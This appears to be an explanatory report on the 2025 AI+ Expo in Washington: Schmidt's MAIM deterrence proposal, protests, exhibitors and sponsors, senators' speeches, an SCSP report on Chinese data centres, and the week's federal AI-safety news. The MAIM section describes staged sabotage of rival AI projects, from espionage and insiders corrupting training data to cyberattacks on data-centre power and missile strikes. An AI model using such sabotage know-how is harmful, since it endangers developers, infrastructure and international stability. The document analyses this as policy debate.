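Schmidt's proposed answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which no state tries to dominate through AI because its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. It is modeled on mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers do not attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation. The concept seems to come from the March 2025 paper, whose abstract includes the words "We introduce the concept", although Goldman traces it to *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher.

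The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply, and after that it could use missiles or threaten other targets. Schmidt's keynote skipped the milder steps and talked about bombing, but the paper calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and suggests that states avoid them by improving their ability to disable rival AI projects with cyberattacks. The paper argues that states already face this mutual threat and should make the standoff safer by agreeing in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them.

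That advice fits badly with the Apollo-scale project PJ Maykish of SCSP proposed. The paper that Schmidt, SCSP's chairman, co-wrote warns that a government crash program for superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) would alarm China and invite attack. Maykish's goal was more modest, but Beijing might not believe the project would stop there.

MAIM depends on rivals being able to see what each other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, since a single flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. It is harder to judge which training run will set off the recursion. A state could act too early and attack an ordinary commercial project, or act too late to achieve anything. Hendrycks and colleagues say there is no neat technical way to set such thresholds, but hope that inspections, perhaps by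 AI systems that keep commercial secrets, will help.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Delaying a training run by two months does not close a six-month gap, so the rival would have to sabotage its target repeatedly while the target improved its security. The paper replies that defense is harder still, because burying a large data center would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars more, and insiders could still betray it. The paper also counts it as useful cover for an attack that training runs often go wrong by themselves, but a government that blames a bug for its failure has not learned to fear its rivals.

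*Against racing to AGI* (2025) focuses on the risk of escalation. For MAIM to work, the important decision-makers must already believe in it, and there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word" and could mistake sabotage for the start of a war between nuclear powers. The article also argues that better chips and algorithms would make any standoff temporary. A long standoff could encourage states to build AI that strongly favors its owner and polices rivals, which might make the AI more likely to seek power. But the article concedes that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

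This objection about belief looks the most serious to me because "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, accepts its premise, stating that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. That readiness evidently wasn't common knowledge yet in 2026, when Schmidt told Gardels that data centers "might look like targets" and that the United States, China and Russia ought to be discussing this now, as the nuclear powers once negotiated limits on weapons tests. Until they do, MAIM is better as a description of the danger than as a system for controlling it.

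### Protesters and the Red Cross

Goldman heard protesters chanting "No tech for genocide" during the keynote and says they were outside. Poulson, a journalist openly critical of the Expo, says three members of the anti-war group Code Pink held up two Palestinian flags inside the room until guards forced them out. His account is more detailed and probably right, though others may have been outside. The protesters objected to Schmidt's support for Israel's war in Gaza and to Google's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Schmidt no longer ran Google, but his Expo was hosting the Israeli embassy.

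Code Pink had already interrupted Condoleezza Rice and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who now works for the data company Palantir. By Wednesday guards were searching bags for flags, according to Poulson's *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions*. At the request of Palantir's staff, guards also removed Poulson and another journalist, Max Blumenthal, from the exhibition hall for filming the removal of a third journalist. SCSP said its rules forbade filming without permission. Olivia DiNucci, a Code Pink organizer, said the group partly wanted to tell job-seekers they need not spend their lives on "research and innovation for death and destruction".

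The International Committee of the Red Cross had a booth that displayed graffiti-style questions, including "Does AI make wars better or worse?" Schmidt's comments to Gardels the following year bear on that question. He argued that a $500 drone flying through a single window is far better than artillery flattening a city block, and said he had seen little harm to bystanders from drones with trained operators. But he expected humans to stop approving every shot. If one side lets its drones fire without permission, he said, the other will find it hard to hold back, as happened with poison gas in the First World War.

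## Companies, politicians and announcements at the Expo

Most of the exhibitors around the Red Cross had come to sell something, hire people or influence policy. Goldman noticed "soft lobbying" throughout the hall. The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy, called the Expo America's "own military-civil fusion fair". Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

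### On the floor

OpenAI was promoting o3, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. The company had just delivered it to Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI staff had carried the model's weights there by hand, on encrypted hard drives. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's permission. Los Alamos was also moving Venado to a classified network in 2025, so its scientists could not reach the model over the internet as ordinary customers do.

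The new delivery came under an agreement that was already four months old. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported the agreement on January 30, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was spending a lot of time with the new administration. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) did not make its own announcement until August 28, when it said that o3 was running on Venado for all three weapons laboratories, and that the machine would help study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. In December OpenAI signed a wider memorandum with the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information, with projects left to later agreements.

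Tesla demonstrated its self-driving technology. According to *Inside AI+ Expo 2025*, by the public relations firm Qorvis, the company also showed its Cybercab, a car designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla was about to start a robotaxi service in Austin. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, was pressing lawmakers over the rules for autonomous vehicles, and many of the people who would write those rules worked a short drive from the convention center.

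In the drone arena, service members in virtual reality headsets raced drones around an obstacle course built by the U.S. National Drone Association, a new advocacy group. Schmidt told his audience to go and watch, because some of the young competitors were "beating the much bigger adults".

The racing drones cost $1,500 each. Their manufacturer, Building Momentum of Virginia, complies with the federal ban on Chinese parts and gets some components from Croatia instead. An executive told The Wire China that the drone would have cost a third as much with Chinese parts (about $500) and four times as much with only American ones (about $6,000). The drones that Ukraine had just used against Russia's bombers cost roughly $800, and Axios' *Future of Defense* (2025) quoted an analyst who said they contained Chinese components. The prices are not directly comparable, because a racing drone is not a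 weapon and large orders would presumably lower its price. But the generals at the Exchange who admired Ukraine's prices could not legally have bought the same parts.

There was the same gap among the robot dogs. Boston Dynamics charges up to $250,000 for Spot, and a Swiss rival costs even more, while the police in Pullman, Washington, had bought a Chinese Unitree model for around $3,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Unitree is much smaller and simpler. The Swiss company's representative said his customers wouldn't consider anything Chinese because of quality, safety and politics.

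OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic sponsored the Expo's hackathon, according to a contestant's blog post, *AI Expo Hackathon* (yli12313, 2025). Teams could choose between challenges, and the blogger's team spent a few hours on one about drones, which had a large cash prize, before settling for an easier one from OpenAI. On the second day the three-person team built "Project Perception", a system for detecting human emotions during hostage rescues or when looking for threats. The judges seemed interested but did not put the team through to the final. A day is much too short to test whether such a system identifies emotions correctly, which would matter a great deal in a hostage rescue.

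Visitors were less sure of America's lead than they had been in 2024. At the first Expo, speakers had said China's AI industry was up to three years behind, and Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, had said that "there is no tech scene in China." In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as American ones. At the second Expo, a defense contractor invited people to vote with ping-pong balls on whether the Pentagon or Beijing had the better AI arsenal. NTD's *The Hidden Front in the US–China AI Race* (2025) reported that the vote was a tie.

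### What sponsors were paying for

The top sponsor was Rhombus Power, whose software predicts threats for military and intelligence agencies. Bajraktari (2025) announced this in a newsletter, *AI+ Expo Registration is HERE and We're Announcing the Top Sponsor*, and promised exhibitors "unparalleled opportunities to connect with key decision-makers". Microsoft and Google sponsored the event too, as SCSP (2025) announced in May. Other sponsors included the arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and the chip designers Qualcomm, Arm and AMD.

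The promise of access was realistic. DARPA sent the office that helps small businesses win its contracts, and the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy were on the floor. One exhibitor, Sustainment, makes software that connects defense buyers with small American manufacturers they might otherwise overlook, so a hall full of both was close to ideal for it. Sponsors could also get some publicity. AI Today printed a friendly two-page interview with Rhombus's founder, Anshu Roy, but didn't mention there that his company was the top sponsor.

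In SCSP's *Palantir, Accenture Federal Services, American Security Fund, Windsurf, and Arm Partner* (2025), Palantir's head of defense, Mike Gallagher, said the United States was in an "AI arms race" with China and had to win it to "prevent World War III". Gallagher may well believe this, having led the House committee on competition with China before he joined the company. But the Expo's message was also useful to Palantir, which sells data software to the military, because a government that agrees with Gallagher will probably buy more of that software.

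SCSP also had seven media partners, including Politico, Foreign Affairs and Foreign Policy. Bajraktari said in SCSP's *POLITICO, Punchbowl News, AIScoop, Cipher Brief, Foreign Policy, Foreign Affairs* (2025) that they would "help amplify the exciting conversations" at the Expo. That role is awkward for a news organisation that might also want to criticise the event. The Wire China, whose sister company WireScreen was a sponsor, had a milder version of this problem and disclosed the connection to its readers.

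### Senators, a cabinet secretary and a governor

Three Republican senators, Todd Young of Indiana, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, spoke on the second and third days. Young called for much more public money for science, saying "We ought to be doubling public research right now," according to Nextgov's *Republican legislators voice support for public funding in AI research* (2025). He described research, talent and strong institutions as the country's offense against China, and export controls as its defense. He said the controls would need frequent revision so that adversaries "aren't given the keys to the kingdom". Rounds also argued for research money, and wanted regulation light enough to keep AI developers from moving abroad. Both asked companies to bring their problems to Congress, and Young said he preferred that they also propose a solution.

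Ricketts explained why voters in Nebraska should care who wins. If Chinese companies supply the chips, models and software that everyone uses, he said, "they're going to censor their enemies—that means us." Chinese models do censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. His argument is weaker in assuming that a Chinese lead would make Americans dependent on Chinese products, since Congress can keep them out of the United States, as it had already done with drones for federal agencies. His worry applies better to poorer countries that might choose Chinese systems because they are cheap.

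Energy Secretary Chris Wright praised the national laboratories in his conversation with Bajraktari. He said they compete to innovate fastest but are also "very cooperative", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL showcases latest innovations at AI+ Expo*. He also cited the race with China to defend tax credits for nuclear and geothermal power, some of which his own party was trying to repeal.

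Wright called basic science "critical" to what government should fund, yet the White House had just proposed to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half and to reduce key research programs in his own department. The Wire China found that speakers rarely discussed these cuts in public. A Princeton professor on a nuclear fusion panel was an exception. He said the budget request was supposed to spare AI, fusion and quantum research, but that "all of my budget has been cut" even though he worked on all three.

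The senators' plea for research had made only modest progress by 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reported that Rounds and several colleagues had reintroduced a bill to make the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data, permanent. Young and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, revived another bill, which would open up federal datasets and offer prizes for research. They first introduced it in 2024, and it cleared a committee that year with broad industry support, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), but they failed to get it into the larger bill they hoped would carry it.

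Tate Reeves, the Republican governor of Mississippi, gave a keynote and promoted his state as a place to build data centers. He told Goldman that he wanted to talk to the people who decide "where they're making capital investments in the future". A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, so these companies badly need the land and power a governor can offer. SCSP's *The Countdown is On* listed Reeves as a speaker again for May 2026. Wright also came back. Many people were by then worried about their jobs, and he conceded that AI would be disruptive but expected the benefits to be "massively larger" (The National, *AI will be 'disruptive' but promises larger positives, US energy secretary says*, 2026).

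Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State, and Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, were among the most prominent speakers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's account names both and Goldman's mentions Rice, but neither quotes them. Rice's appearance drew more notice for Code Pink's interruption than for what she said.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued that America's disadvantage against China would grow if authors and publishers won their lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta for training models on their work without permission. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the companies should have the work for free, because Congress could let them train on it and require them to pay.

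### SCSP's report on Chinese data centers

On May 29, just before the Expo, Bajraktari presented SCSP's report *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* to a group of defense reporters. He told them they were getting it before SCSP posted it on its website, according to the Defense Writers Group transcript (2025). SCSP produced the report with Strider Technologies, an intelligence company whose chief executive, Greg Levesque, then spoke at the Expo.

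The report counted more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. According to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, the report recommended that the United States restrict developers of security-related AI infrastructure, use China's dependence on foreign software as leverage, and work with allies to track and counter Chinese projects abroad. It also urged companies to monitor Chinese activity and stop their technology from leaking. This advice is sensible, but it is also good for Strider's business.

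Bajraktari told reporters that whoever came first would "set the rules of the road for the rest of the world". The count of data centers is weak evidence for that claim, and it includes projects that were only planned.

Later policies are hard to trace to the report, partly because the government was already moving in the same direction. In May the Commerce Department had issued guidance that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export law. The nearest match to the proposals in *AI Today* is the Genesis Mission, a federal program that brings together government, national laboratories and companies to speed up science with AI. It resembles SCSP's plan for government scientific data more than PJ Maykish's Apollo-scale project, because it aims at scientific discoveries rather than artificial general intelligence. There is no good evidence that SCSP was decisive in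 either case.

### How much attention AI safety got

Amir Sadovnik, who leads research at Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research, thought the Expo had paid less attention to "the security of AI models themselves" than to their use in national security. He was there to demonstrate tools for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does.

His session was the only one on that subject among the 35 talks and demonstrations in the three-day booth schedule of the U.S. Department of Energy (2025). Most of the others were about using AI for research, such as designing proteins or finding minerals. The schedule is not representative of the whole Expo, because the department's scientists had come mainly to show their research and the eight main stages had a different programme. But Sadovnik's impression was of the whole event, and it fits with what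 the senators said about regulation, which they discussed mainly as something that might slow American companies down.

Stephen LaMarca of AMT, a manufacturing trade group, came away with a somewhat better impression. In *AI+ Expo 2025* (2025), he writes that he heard "thoughtful calls for AI safety standards" amid the military displays and found the war-ethics booth haunting. He doesn't say who made those calls or what standards they wanted.

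Speakers talked more about theft. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, has to double its cybersecurity budget every year because it is the world's "No. 1 espionage target". Theft is a serious concern, and it affects safety too, because a developer cannot control a stolen model. But protecting a model from theft does not show whether it will behave as its owners intend.

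### Other events in Washington that week

The Commerce Department made the week's most important federal announcement on AI safety on June 3, the second day of the Expo, but not at the event. It turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created to test advanced models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. The new center would still test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, compare American AI with that of rivals, and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome.

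Lutnick talked about CAISI that evening at the AI Honors, a black-tie gala at the Waldorf Astoria. He described the center as a place where people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), by the gala's host, Washington AI Network.

Also on June 3, state lawmakers at the USA AI Summit, a separate event, attacked a plan in the Republican budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat in Virginia's legislature, called it "reckless and irresponsible" in Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), and lawmakers from Texas and Utah also opposed it. Axios's AI+ DC Summit is also separate from the Expo, despite the similar name, though an Axios reporter moderated a session at the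 Expo on June 4.

Senators softened the ban by applying it only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in federal AI money, as set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill. Young was still looking for a national standard the following January. He argued in Nextgov's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026) that investors would stop putting money into AI if they lost faith in the regulatory system, though by then he accepted that a federal standard would have to take account of state laws.
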